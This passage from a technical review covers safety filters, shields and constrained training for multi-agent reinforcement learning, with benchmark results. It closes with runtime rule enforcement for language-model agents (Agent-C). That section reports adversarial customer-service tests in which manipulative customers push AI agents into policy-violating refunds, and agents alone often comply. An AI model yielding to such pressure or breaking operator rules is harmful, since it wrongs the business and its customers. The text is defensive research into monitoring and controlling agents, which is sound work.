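The absence of collisions overstates how safe the shield is, because with three agents that see one cell, it ran out of safe actions in two runs out of five. A real system would then need another way to stay safe. A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents where they were. They reached their targets in about 5% of runs with two agents and less than 1% with three.

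A shared plan can sometimes replace observation. In another example from Yang and Yoshida, two agents know where they start but see nothing, and their shields contain an agreed sequence of moves. Both agents reach their targets without a collision or a shield failure. This works because the moves have predictable effects, so each agent can infer where the other is.

### Relying on what other agents promise

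A local shield sometimes can't exist unless it may assume something about the other agents. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with ten cars driving in a line, where the system doesn't control the front car and each of the others must stay less than 200 m behind the car ahead without touching it. A car in the middle can keep its distance from the car ahead, but it can't prevent the car behind from hitting it. After such a crash it comes to a standstill and can no longer control the distance ahead. A shield for this car alone therefore can't guarantee that distance without assuming that the car behind won't hit it.

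Brorholt and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from program verification. The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without any assumption, that it won't hit the car in front. The next car's shield takes that guarantee as an assumption and provides one of its own, and so on up the line. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Computing each shield therefore involves only these three variables, while a central shield would need 19 (ten speeds and nine distances). Brorholt and colleagues report that the time to compute shields fell from hours to seconds, and the cars exchange no messages while driving.

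The cars still cannot take some safe joint actions. Two cars that always braked together could safely drive very close to each other. But the promise covers only the car behind, so each car has to leave enough room for the car ahead to brake as hard as it can.

The chain of guarantees also has to start with a shield that doesn't rely on another shield's guarantee. If the ten cars drove on a ring road, every car would have another behind it, and no shield could provide that first guarantee. Adalat and colleagues remove this restriction with contracts, which give each agent a promise to keep and let it rely on all the other promises. The computer checks the whole contract at once for two conditions. First, the promises together must imply the safety rule for the team. Second, in every situation the team can reach, each agent must have a list of permitted actions such that any combination of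 these actions keeps all the promises and leads to another situation with such lists. The proof avoids circularity by induction over time, like the proof for backup plans, so no agent's safety depends on an unchecked promise.

For the two robots, a contract selects a rectangle inside the triangle. If the contract requires the second robot to stand still, the first may drive at up to 2 m/s. If it limits the second to 0.5 m/s, the first may drive at up to 1.5 m/s. Different contracts allow different safe joint actions, but only one contract applies at a time. A learning algorithm tries the certified contracts during training and favours those that bring the team the most reward. The agents must all know which contract is in force, and they change it only between runs.

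In one test task, two agents must stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. If the agents on the plates may leave at any moment, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, so it can never finish the task. If the other two promise in a contract to stay on their plates, the shield can let the runner through.

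No set of separate shields without promises could enforce this rule or the rules in two more of the six tasks. In the other three tasks, contracts led to higher rewards than ordinary local shields did, and these rewards were close to those of a team with one central controller and a central shield. But finding contracts took a laborious search. For a platoon with two controlled cars, the computer went through 12,001 candidates and certified 22. No task involved more than three controlled agents, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for a large team. The method also doesn't guarantee the best safe behaviour unless the library includes a contract that permits it.

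### Conflicting constraints

Filters that treat each pair separately have another weakness, which a central computer doesn't fix. For example, three robots, A, B and C, are on one track in that order. They must stay at least 1 m apart and can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². B is standing still, while A approaches it from the left and C from the right, each 2.75 m away and moving at 2 m/s.

Each pair is safe when considered alone. If A brakes and B moves away from it, the distance between them shrinks by only 1 m, to 1.75 m. The same is true of B and C. If A and C both brake, each needs 2 m to stop, so they end up 1.5 m apart, which also satisfies the rule. But B is between them and needs 1 m on each side, so A and C must be at least 2 m apart. A violation is already unavoidable, although every pairwise check passes. To avoid it, A and C would have had to start braking when each was 3 m from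 B.

Researchers call such states leaky corners. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows one in a simulation with three air taxis. Each pair starts inside its own safe set and all three try to avoid a collision, yet they come closer than the rule allows. A filter that used the true safe set for all three would prevent this, but that set is hard to compute. For two air taxis, the value function depends on five variables, and computing it took up to an hour on a graphics processor. A third aircraft would bring the total to nine variables, which is too many to compute on a grid.

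Even rare conflicts between constraints can cause collisions in the flock. When Mehmood and colleagues doubled the number of robots from 15 to 30, at least one pair collided in 27 of 100 runs. The robots collided because neighbours' constraints sometimes left a robot's backup controller with no permitted action. This happened in only about one in 5,000 of the states in which a backup controller was active. Their safety theorem doesn't rule out these collisions, because it assumes that the backup controller always has a permitted action.

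Mehmood and colleagues then made the robots switch to the backup controller earlier. Each robot calculates the largest amount by which all its constraints could tighten at once without ruling out every action. If a robot had to accelerate by at least 0.2 and at most 0.8, this amount would be 0.3. The backup controller takes over when the amount falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 15, one run in 100 had a collision, and with a threshold of 30, none did. The share of time under the backup controller rose from 4.79% to 9.38%. The extra time is modest, but there is no proof that switching earlier prevents collisions, and 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

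### Deadlock

In a deadlock, the agents still have safe actions but make no progress. (Mehmood and colleagues also use "deadlock" for the case in which a robot has no permitted action left.) The two robots on the track deadlock if they keep proposing 2 and 1 m/s and can't reverse. The permitted closing speed shrinks with the gap, so both slow down and stop in front of each other, as the single robot did in front of the pillar.

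If the robots can reverse, the central filter's smallest total correction gives the second robot a negative speed once the gap is less than 1 m. As the gap approaches zero, the first robot drives forward at 0.5 m/s and the second reverses at the same speed. This ends the deadlock in favour of the robot that proposed the higher speed, which may not be the one with the more urgent task. With the equal split, the robots stop whether or not they can reverse, because each robot's own limit falls to zero, which doesn't require either to back away.

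Vinod and colleagues measured how often deadlock occurs with their central filter by starting the drones from 500 random arrangements. No drone collided and the quadratic program always had a solution, but the drones completed the task in only 80.6% of runs. The other 97 runs ended in deadlock.

### The layered method from MIT and Berkeley

Choi and colleagues try to prevent both problems before they reach the filter. Their method combines a learned base policy that avoids crowded situations, a module that selects the most urgent neighbour, and a filter applied only to the agent and that neighbour.

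Choi and colleagues first calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid another whatever the other does. This range is 1 m for drones that must stay 0.5 m apart, and 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart. If at most one neighbour is within this range, and the pair is still inside its own safe set, the agent can coordinate with that neighbour while all the others keep away by themselves. They prove this only from the point of view of one agent, and its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with each other.

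During training, an agent receives a penalty when more than one other agent is within its conflict range and approaching. The penalty grows with their closeness and speed of approach. A single neighbour incurs no penalty, since the filter can handle it. The filter is off for the first half of training, so that the agents learn the task without restrictions. It then starts with a required distance of zero, which increases in steps to the full value.

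At run time, each agent evaluates a barrier function for every neighbour it observes and selects the neighbour with the lowest value. The two agents in a pair can each solve the same small optimisation problem for both of them, then execute their own part of the solution. To do this, each must know the other's proposed action, position and velocity. If the other agent doesn't cooperate, a second version of the filter assumes worst-case behaviour from it.

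In simulations with four drones, the method and two alternatives all worked well. With eight drones starting and finishing in parallel lines, their results differed widely. A near-collision here means a recorded moment when two drones are closer than the required distance.

| Method, with eight drones | Goals reached | Moments with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions learned without a model | 100% | 9.1% |
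| Barrier filter that ignores acceleration limits | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 100% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the layered method, which has an exact model of the drones, while the learned barrier functions do not. Choi and colleagues also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, one drone missed a waypoint because the filter kept it away from the others, and the flight took 25.29 seconds. Each time is from a single flight, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions, which the drones would otherwise have had to sense themselves.

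Air taxis are a harder case because, in the simulation, they must fly at 30 m/s or faster and can turn only slowly. Choi and colleagues simulated eight of them merging into one corridor and sixteen on two crossing corridors over the San Francisco Bay Area, with 25 runs for each policy.

| Policy | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
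|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without filter or penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Trained with filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Full layered method | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method is clearly the fastest, but its safety advantage is less certain. On the crossing corridors it had almost the same share of near-collisions as the policy trained without regard for safety, and the share did not fall to zero in either scenario. This fits the proof, which covers pairs of aircraft but not encounters among three or more.

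How much the penalty helps also depends on the vehicle. In a test with six drones, the full method reached 2.42 of 3 waypoints on average, compared with 2.33 without the penalty and 2.11 for a policy trained without filter or penalty, so most of the improvement came from training with the filter. For air taxis merging into one corridor, adding the penalty cut travel time by more than a quarter, perhaps because aircraft that can't stop have more to gain from avoiding crowded airspace early.

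### How the cost grows

Filters for teams differ most in what they have to compute again when another agent joins.

| Approach | What grows with the number of agents n | Largest team in the examples above | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central quadratic program | Constraints, roughly with n² | 6 drones | Under 0.1 s per step |
| Central shield | Joint actions, exponentially | 2 agents | None given here |
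| Assume-guarantee shields | Number of small shields, one per controlled agent | 10 cars, 9 of them controlled | Seconds instead of hours, in advance |
| Contracts | Possible combinations of promises, exponentially | 3 agents | Up to 12,001 candidates, in advance |
| Distributed Simplex | Constraints per agent, with its number of neighbours | 30 robots | One linear program per agent and step under the backup controller |
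| Layered method | Pairs to evaluate, but with one shared value function | 16 air taxis | Up to one hour, in advance |

The central quadratic program scales fairly well with the number of agents. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, and Vinod and colleagues found that computing time rose only moderately as they added agents in simulation. In practice, the program is limited by communication, because all proposals must reach one computer and return within a tenth of a second, and by the whole team's dependence on that computer.

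The figures come from different machines and tasks, so readers can't use them to rank the methods by speed. But the two largest teams in the table used filters that work pair by pair, which keeps the computation small by leaving out conflicts among three or more agents. Checking every group of three would mean checking 120 groups for ten agents, and a larger group can be in danger even if every group of three within it is safe. The assume-guarantee shields avoid this difficulty for the ten cars because each car in a line of traffic, unlike drones that can meet in any combination, interacts only with the car ahead and the car behind.

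## Constraints in training and constraints at run time

The air taxis in the layered method flew faster partly because their base policy had learned to avoid crowded airspace, so the filter had less to correct. Training can therefore do some of a filter's work. However, the usual method of training under a constraint applies the constraint to the average over many runs, while a filter applies it to each run.

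### The constrained Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error so that it collects more reward. When the policy must also respect a limit, researchers usually model the task as a constrained Markov decision process. Each step brings a reward r and a cost c, and the learner has to

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

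E is the average over all runs that the policy π might produce, and d is the limit. Many papers also give later steps less weight.

The standard way to solve this problem is to put a price λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, on cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

If a policy exceeds the limit, a high enough price makes L as low as one likes. If it complies, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy with the best worst-case L is therefore the solution to the original problem. Algorithms work in the reverse order. They improve the policy at the current price and then adjust the price in the direction that lowers L:

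λₖ₊₁ = max{0, λₖ + η(J_C(πₖ) − d)},

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy spends too much and falls while it spends less than the limit.

Suppose a team can follow a cautious plan, with cost 2 and reward 3, or a bold plan, with cost 6 and reward 5. Its average cost may not exceed 4. With a multiplier λ on this constraint, a plan's value is its reward minus λ(cost − 4), which is 3 + 2λ for the cautious plan and 5 − 2λ for the bold one. Both values equal 4 at λ = 0.5. The best policy chooses either plan with equal probability before each run, for an average reward of 4 and an average cost of 4.

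Reversing the order generally gives only an upper bound on the reward. The difference between this bound and the best achievable reward is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof depends on randomisation, which makes it possible to find a policy whose average reward and cost lie at any chosen point between those of two others. Without the coin toss, the team's best option would be the cautious plan, which earns 3, and the gap would be 1. An uncertain model can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie between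 two bounds, and the gap vanishes when the bounds coincide.

### Which policy the guarantee covers

Even with a zero duality gap, training can end on a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose the team's Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.4, with η = 0.1 and a limit of 4. The bold plan is then worth more, so the team incurs a cost of 6 and the multiplier rises to 0.6. Now the cautious plan is worth more, so the team incurs a cost of 2 and the multiplier falls back to 0.4. The policies' average cost is 4, which meets the limit, but training ends on just one of them, and that policy costs either 2 or 6 in every run.

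This is a known weakness of the method. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees apply to a policy picked at random from all those produced in training, while practitioners deploy the last one. They add a further penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. In the example, this could mean subtracting 0.05 times the squared difference between the expected cost and 4 from the objective. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.4, the best policy then chooses the bold plan in 75% of runs, at an average cost of 5. The multiplier rises to 0.5, and the next policy chooses each plan half the time.

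A later paper by the same group, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), obtains a guarantee for the final policy from a simpler algorithm. The algorithm rewards randomness in the policy and slightly shrinks the multiplier at each update. The paper also drops a common assumption that training may start in any state. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many policy updates with this algorithm and 64 times as many with the earlier method. Both results still concern expected cost.

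Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, derive a bound on the cost during training. Each update changes λ by at least η times the excess cost, so the average excess over K updates is at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK). If λ rises from 0 to 0.5 over 1,000 updates with η = 0.1, the average excess is at most 0.005. They note that this doesn't limit the number of runs that break the rule, and the bound is weak if λ keeps growing because the learner finds no way to reduce cost.

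### One disaster in a hundred runs

Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of its runs, which are disasters, and 0 in the rest. Its expected cost is 1, so it still meets a limit of d = 1. Testing may miss the disasters, because a hundred test runs have a 37% chance of containing none. If the learner updates the Lagrange multiplier after every run, it lowers the multiplier after the 99% of runs that are harmless.

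A limit d on expected cost limits how often disasters happen, since at most a share d/100 of the runs can have a cost of 100 or more. To keep that share to at most one in a million, the designer would have to set d to 0.0001 and then estimate an average cost that small from runs that nearly all have zero cost. A filter that detects the action leading to disaster blocks it in every run, provided that its model and observations are correct.

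Several kinds of training constraint come closer to this. One limits tail risk, often measured as the average cost of the worst 5% of runs (the conditional value at risk). In the example, disasters make up a fifth of those runs, so the value is 20. Lowering it to 1 would mean at most one disaster in 2,000 runs, down from one in 100 but still not zero.

In theory, setting d to zero closes the gap, because if costs are never negative and average zero, almost every run must have zero cost. But no policy can then have an average cost strictly below the limit, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies. The multiplier also can't fall, because no run has a cost below zero, so a single early accident raises it permanently.

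A constraint can also apply to every state. Zhang and colleagues replace the total cost with the worst violation in the whole run and require it to be at most zero wherever that is possible. In their point-mass simulation, the results of an existing method that learns a separate multiplier for each state varied widely between training runs.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) expresses the worst violation in a run as a sum by counting only increases in the peak. If a robot's load overlaps an obstacle by 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 at successive steps, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the peak of 0.6. During training, the networks that predict future increases receive the peak so far, because the next increase depends on it. The constraint still applies to the average peak over many runs.

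Sauté RL (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state that the policy observes, much as the budget filter does. Once the budget falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward. If the penalty is severe enough, the best policy never overspends in a run where it can avoid doing so, so the limit applies to each run rather than to the average over runs. However, a trained neural network only approximates that policy, and the penalty comes after the money is spent, whereas a filter can use the same stored number to block the payment.

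### Teams that share a cost

A team may not be able to use the coin toss that closes the duality gap. Suppose two agents can each spend either 1 or 3 units. Together they earn 3 if both spend 1, 5 if both spend 3, and nothing if they differ. If they share a coin, they can again earn an average of 4 while spending an average of 4 units between them. If they toss separate coins, they differ in half of the runs and earn an average of only 2. Without a shared coin, the best they can do within the limit is to spend 1 each every time and earn 3, but the dual calculation still gives 4.

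*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the duality gap is zero for teams, using a theorem that requires the set of policies to be convex. The set would be convex if the agents could randomize their policies jointly with a shared coin flip. Shmueli and Shperberg's agents choose their actions separately, so they accept that even the best multiplier may not yield the optimum and use the multiplier only as a training signal.

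Shangding Gu and colleagues published the two standard methods for teams, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in 2023. MACPO builds on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as a landmark. At each update, CPO seeks the largest gain in reward that keeps the new policy close to the old one and its predicted cost within a small tolerance. MACPO updates the agents one at a time, and each update accounts for the changes already made to the others. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts λ times the cost signal from the reward signal and limits the size of each policy update.

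Gu and colleagues proved that reward improves steadily while the policies respect their cost limits. According to *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), the methods do not address agents that see only part of their surroundings or have several constraints, and the proofs assume known value functions. In practice the learner estimates these functions from samples, so the proofs don't carry over fully to trained networks.

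A shared cost is also hard to attribute to individual agents. When three robots push a package into an obstacle, an equal penalty can discourage even the robot that was pushing the right way. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the worst violation and divides the cost in proportion. If a new worst violation adds 0.3 to the cost and the sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1, the robots' shares are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03. The calculation measures only the strength of each robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that reduced the overlap with the obstacle is assigned the same share as one that increased it by the same amount.

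Zheng and colleagues tested the methods on this task in simulation, with six training runs each. These are the results with one obstacle:

| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

SafeDiSTL does much better than the older methods here, though part of the difference may come from how it measures the penalty, since the others were penalized for the overlap at every step. It still hit the obstacle in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, it avoided all of them in only 17.4% of runs, slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian. In a traffic simulation with a limit on the number of vehicles in the city centre, it cut the time above the limit to 0.3% of that under reward-only training. It kept 71% of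 the completed trips, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

To reduce the number of real runs needed for training, Shmueli and Shperberg have their agents practise mostly in a learned simulator, which also predicts cost. They tested the method on 12 StarCraft battles with two cost limits each, where cost counts lost units. After 100,000 real steps, it had a lower cost than both older methods in 23 of the 24 settings. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed ten to twenty times as many steps to catch up, but with fifty times as many it beat the new method on both cost and victories in 18 settings. The new method therefore needs fewer real steps but does not improve the eventual result.

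The learned simulator underestimated real cost in 17 of the 18 training runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked, by about a third in two of the settings. They therefore based the penalty for cost on real runs. In a battle of eight against eight, the average cost was 2.05 with this penalty and 2.49 with one based on simulated cost. A penalty fixed far too high was worse than none, because the agents avoided combat and never won. Even with the penalty based on real runs, the method met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some losses, and none of the limits that allowed no losses.

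### Training behind a filter

A filter can protect the system while the base policy is still learning. The learner proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the learner receives the reward for what the system actually did. To the learner, the filter is part of the environment. A policy trained this way with the predictive filter learned to swing up the pendulum without violating a constraint.

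Zhang and colleagues criticise minimal correction as short-sighted because it doesn't maximise the return, the reward over the whole run. The learner can also make up for this if it trains with the filter in place. The robot that stopped in front of the pillar would then get little reward for stopping, so it can learn to propose a detour that the filter hardly has to change.

A perfect filter keeps the system in the safe set whatever the policy proposes, and never changes an action that would have kept it there anyway. Every run behind the filter is therefore safe, and every safe policy passes through unchanged, so the highest return behind the filter equals the highest return of any safe policy. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify training their base policy on reward alone, with no safety penalty. The result doesn't cover a barrier filter that intervenes early, because such a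 filter also changes some safe actions.

### FAITH

FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns both its filter and its base policy. It also trains a safety critic, which predicts the worst violation, and a backup controller, which learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted violation. The filter, critic and backup controller learn from stored experience, including runs in which the backup controller took over. Without such runs, average safety on the point mass fell from 100% to 84%. The base policy learns only from the reward it collects with the filter in place, and at run time the robot needs only the base policy and the filter.

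Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which the base policy did not adapt to the filter, to measure the benefit of training behind it. Without this adaptation, the return in a simulated driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. The finished filter also worked with a new base policy trained behind it, which reached a return of 18.5 without a violation.

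The largest test used the simulated humanoid. Without a filter, the humanoid stayed clear of the protected areas in 80.4% of runs, with a return of 2,428. FAITH raised the safety rate to 99.95% with a return of 2,365, 97% of the unfiltered return. The highest return from a barrier filter with the same safety rate was 2,182. The barrier filter with α(h) = h came within 3 points of FAITH's return but allowed about six times as many violations. The barrier filters corrected a base policy that was trained without them, so FAITH's lead may come as much from the training as from the filter.

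When a push disturbed the humanoid at the start, FAITH kept 85.5% of runs safe and the best barrier filter kept 84.5% safe, a difference small enough to be due to chance. FAITH's return was lower, 80 compared with 115.5, because the robot gave up its balance to stay clear. Zhang and colleagues have also run the controller on a real humanoid, but they report no safety statistics for those runs.

### Distorted learning signals

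A filter can also make learning harder. The robot 1 m from the wall may propose 2 m/s or 3 m/s, and the barrier filter turns both into 1 m/s. The outcomes are identical, so the learner can't use them to rank the proposals. Many algorithms improve a policy by calculating the effect of small changes in the proposed action. If the filter switches entirely to a backup controller, these changes don't affect the executed action, so the calculated effect is zero.

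Cao and colleagues therefore replace the switch with a gradual blend:

a = (1 − w)·â + w·a_safe,

where a_safe is the backup controller's action. The weight w depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary:

w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

A larger p delays the intervention. At m = 0.5, the backup controller has a weight of 27% for p = 2 and 5% for p = 6. The base policy learns p along with its task. At a weight of 27%, a small change in the proposal still has 73% of its normal effect, so the policy still receives a learning signal. The blend shrinks random exploration by the same factor, which makes the system steadier near the boundary. At the boundary, the backup controller has full control.

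Cao and colleagues compared this method with others on simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over rough ground. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Method | Cart-pole: return / violations | Quadrotor: return / violations | Four-legged robot: return / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 478.6 / 74.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 601.5 / 1,896 |
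| Lagrangian training | 474.9 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 17.9 / 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | 448.2 / 43.8 | 132.4 / 877 | 12.9 / 17,502 |
| Simplex filter | 384.5 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| Smooth composition | 477.7 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

The quadrotor result is striking, but the difference in return on the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the Simplex filter did slightly better on a fourth task, regulating blood glucose. A valid barrier function with an exact model would allow no violations, so the barrier filter's results are weak evidence about such filters in general. The Simplex filter had 50 violations on the quadrotor despite relying on a certified backup controller, so the certificate evidently did not hold exactly in that simulation. The zero violations under smooth composition are therefore a test result rather than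 a proven guarantee.

In another cart-pole test, the task required a different position from the one the backup controller steers toward. With abrupt switching, the filter intervened less often as the policy learned, until the rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the backup controller's weight kept shrinking. The method also learned on a real cart-pole in three runs, with a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times a second.

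FAITH treats its filter as part of the environment and still learns well, although Cao and colleagues warn that this makes learning ambiguous. The training algorithms probably explain the difference. FAITH's base policy learns from the returns of the actions it proposed, which works even if the filter responds abruptly. The algorithm of Cao and colleagues traces the effect of small changes in the executed action back to the policy, so it loses its learning signal where the filter switches abruptly.

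A policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. Behind the barrier filter, a robot that always proposes 3 m/s towards the wall gets the same reward as one that slows down by itself, so training does not favour the second robot. If the filter fails or someone removes it, the first robot crashes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how their base policies behave without the filter. A penalty for each intervention, like the one ElSayed-Aly and colleagues add to their shield, trains the policy to make safer proposals. It also changes the objective, so the policy may avoid useful actions near the boundary.

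### When to train, when to filter and when to do both

Training alone suits limits on averages, such as those for energy use or traffic in a city centre, where an occasional excess does little harm. It may also be the only option when nobody can compute a safe set or intercept actions in time, but SafeDiSTL's results show how many violations can remain. A filter alone suits a base policy that engineers can't retrain, such as a human pilot, or one that already needs few corrections.

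If a single violation is unacceptable and the filter would often have to intervene, it is better to train the base policy with the filter active and keep the filter in place afterwards. Engineers should verify the filter before training, because the policy proposes its worst actions at the start. They should also track how often the filter intervenes. If the rate stops falling, as it did on the cart-pole, the policy may have stopped learning, and a smoother filter or another training algorithm may help. Engineers can measure how much the policy depends on the filter by switching the filter off in simulation.

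An average limit and a hard limit can also apply to the same resource. Suppose a team may use 4 units per run on average and never more than 6. Training can meet the average by balancing runs that use less than 4 units against runs that use more, while a filter that keeps a running total stops any run at 6.

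## Filters for language-model agents

If a robot proposes to drive at 2 m/s and the limit is 1 m/s, a filter can return 1 m/s. A language-model agent instead proposes text, which may be a call to a software tool, such as "refund order 118 to this card", or a message to a person. Filters for such agents lack much of what the earlier methods rely on.

In general, a filter can't compute the nearest safe action for a language-model agent, because text has no natural measure of distance. "Refund order 118" and "refund order 119" differ by one character but send money to different customers, while two ways of declining a request may have almost no words in common and still have the same effect. A filter can still lower a number inside a call, such as a payment amount.

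Filters for language-model agents also lack a reliable model of what an action will lead to. A robot's filter can calculate a braking distance, but no equation predicts how a customer will answer an email or what a website will show after a click. Without a simulator, a language-model agent's filter can't check a backup plan through to the end.

The filter also cannot observe much of the state directly. Only the shop's database shows who owns an order, and the customer's consent may be one sentence in a long conversation that also contains false claims. The filter has to query the database and interpret the conversation before it can check anything.

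### Exact rules for tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a filter that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Developers write these rules in a small language with five basic forms. "Forall" requires every call to a tool to meet a condition, and "Exists" requires at least one call that does. "Before" requires an earlier call to B for every call to A, and "After" requires a later one. "Seq" requires a call to A followed by a call to B at some point in the run. A rule can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls, and facts in the tools' databases, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply.

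Suppose a customer asks about an order without having identified herself. A rule requires that, before the agent opens an order, it has looked up the customer by email and found the order's owner. Agent-C then works as follows:

1. The model proposes to open the order.
2. Agent-C reads the owner's identity from the database.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
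4. Z3, a program that solves such formulas, searches for any continuation of the run that would satisfy the rules. There is none, because no later call can supply an earlier lookup.
5. Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another.
6. The model proposes to look up the customer by email. The solver finds a continuation that complies, so the call goes through.

The solver has two minutes. As the algorithm is written, a call passes only if the solver reports a solution, so running out of time counts as a rejection.

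Because Agent-C checks whether the run can still comply, it can also handle duties that must be met later. If every opened file must eventually be closed, the agent may open one, since it could close it afterwards. If another rule forbade closing files, the solver would find no valid continuation and Agent-C would refuse to open any. This look-ahead covers only the rules, so the solver may assume that any future call will be available and will work. If a rule requires the agent to ship a product after charging for it, Agent-C allows the charge even when the product is out of stock, unless another rule checks the stock first. Agent-C therefore establishes only that compliance is logically possible, which is a weaker guarantee than membership in the safe set.

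When the model ends the conversation, Agent-C checks the record once more. If a duty such as closing a file is still unmet, the run ends with an error and the file stays open. The proofs therefore guarantee that the rules can still be satisfied after every call Agent-C passes, but they guarantee compliance only for runs that end without this error.

### Regenerating a rejected call

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and Agent-C uses these probabilities in place of a distance. If Agent-C has access to them, as with models whose weights are public, it has the model generate the tool's name first and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the finished call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and makes the rejected choice less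 likely. The call that passes is therefore fairly probable under the model, though not necessarily the most probable one that complies.

Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the entire call and prompts the model again. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent completed 42.1% of shop tasks when Agent-C could go back within a call and 36.5% when it had to start over. Going back also discarded fewer tokens (short pieces of text), 18 per invocation instead of 257. If no acceptable call appears after a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the agent's context and executes nothing.

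### Agent-C in customer service

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. It contains 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. They gave each group 17 additional adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, a customer insists on a refund to PayPal for an order she paid for by card, threatens to complain, and tries to keep the agent from calling in a human colleague.

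Across all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the rules in 77.4% of runs on its own and in 100% with Agent-C. GPT-5's rate rose from 83.7% to 100%. Without Agent-C, the rates varied widely by type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the rules in 93% of the ordinary shop tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones.

The tests with the open models also included two other guards, DynaGuard and AgentSpec. DynaGuard is a language model that judges the agent's behaviour against a written policy, and AgentSpec checks calls against programmed rules. In the table, a completed task counts only if the agent also followed the rules, and harm means an adversarial customer got something the policy forbids.

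| Agent | Shop: rules kept | Shop: completed | Airline: rules kept | Airline: completed | Shop: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
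| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |

The perfect scores for following the rules are close to what the proof guarantees, provided that the policy means the same thing in the evaluation as in the formal rules. The completion rates are more informative, and Agent-C raised them for every model in the table. In the shop, Qwen3-32B completed more than twice as many tasks with Agent-C, apparently because a rejected call sent the agent back to the step it had skipped. DynaGuard made the agent follow more rules there but complete far fewer tasks.

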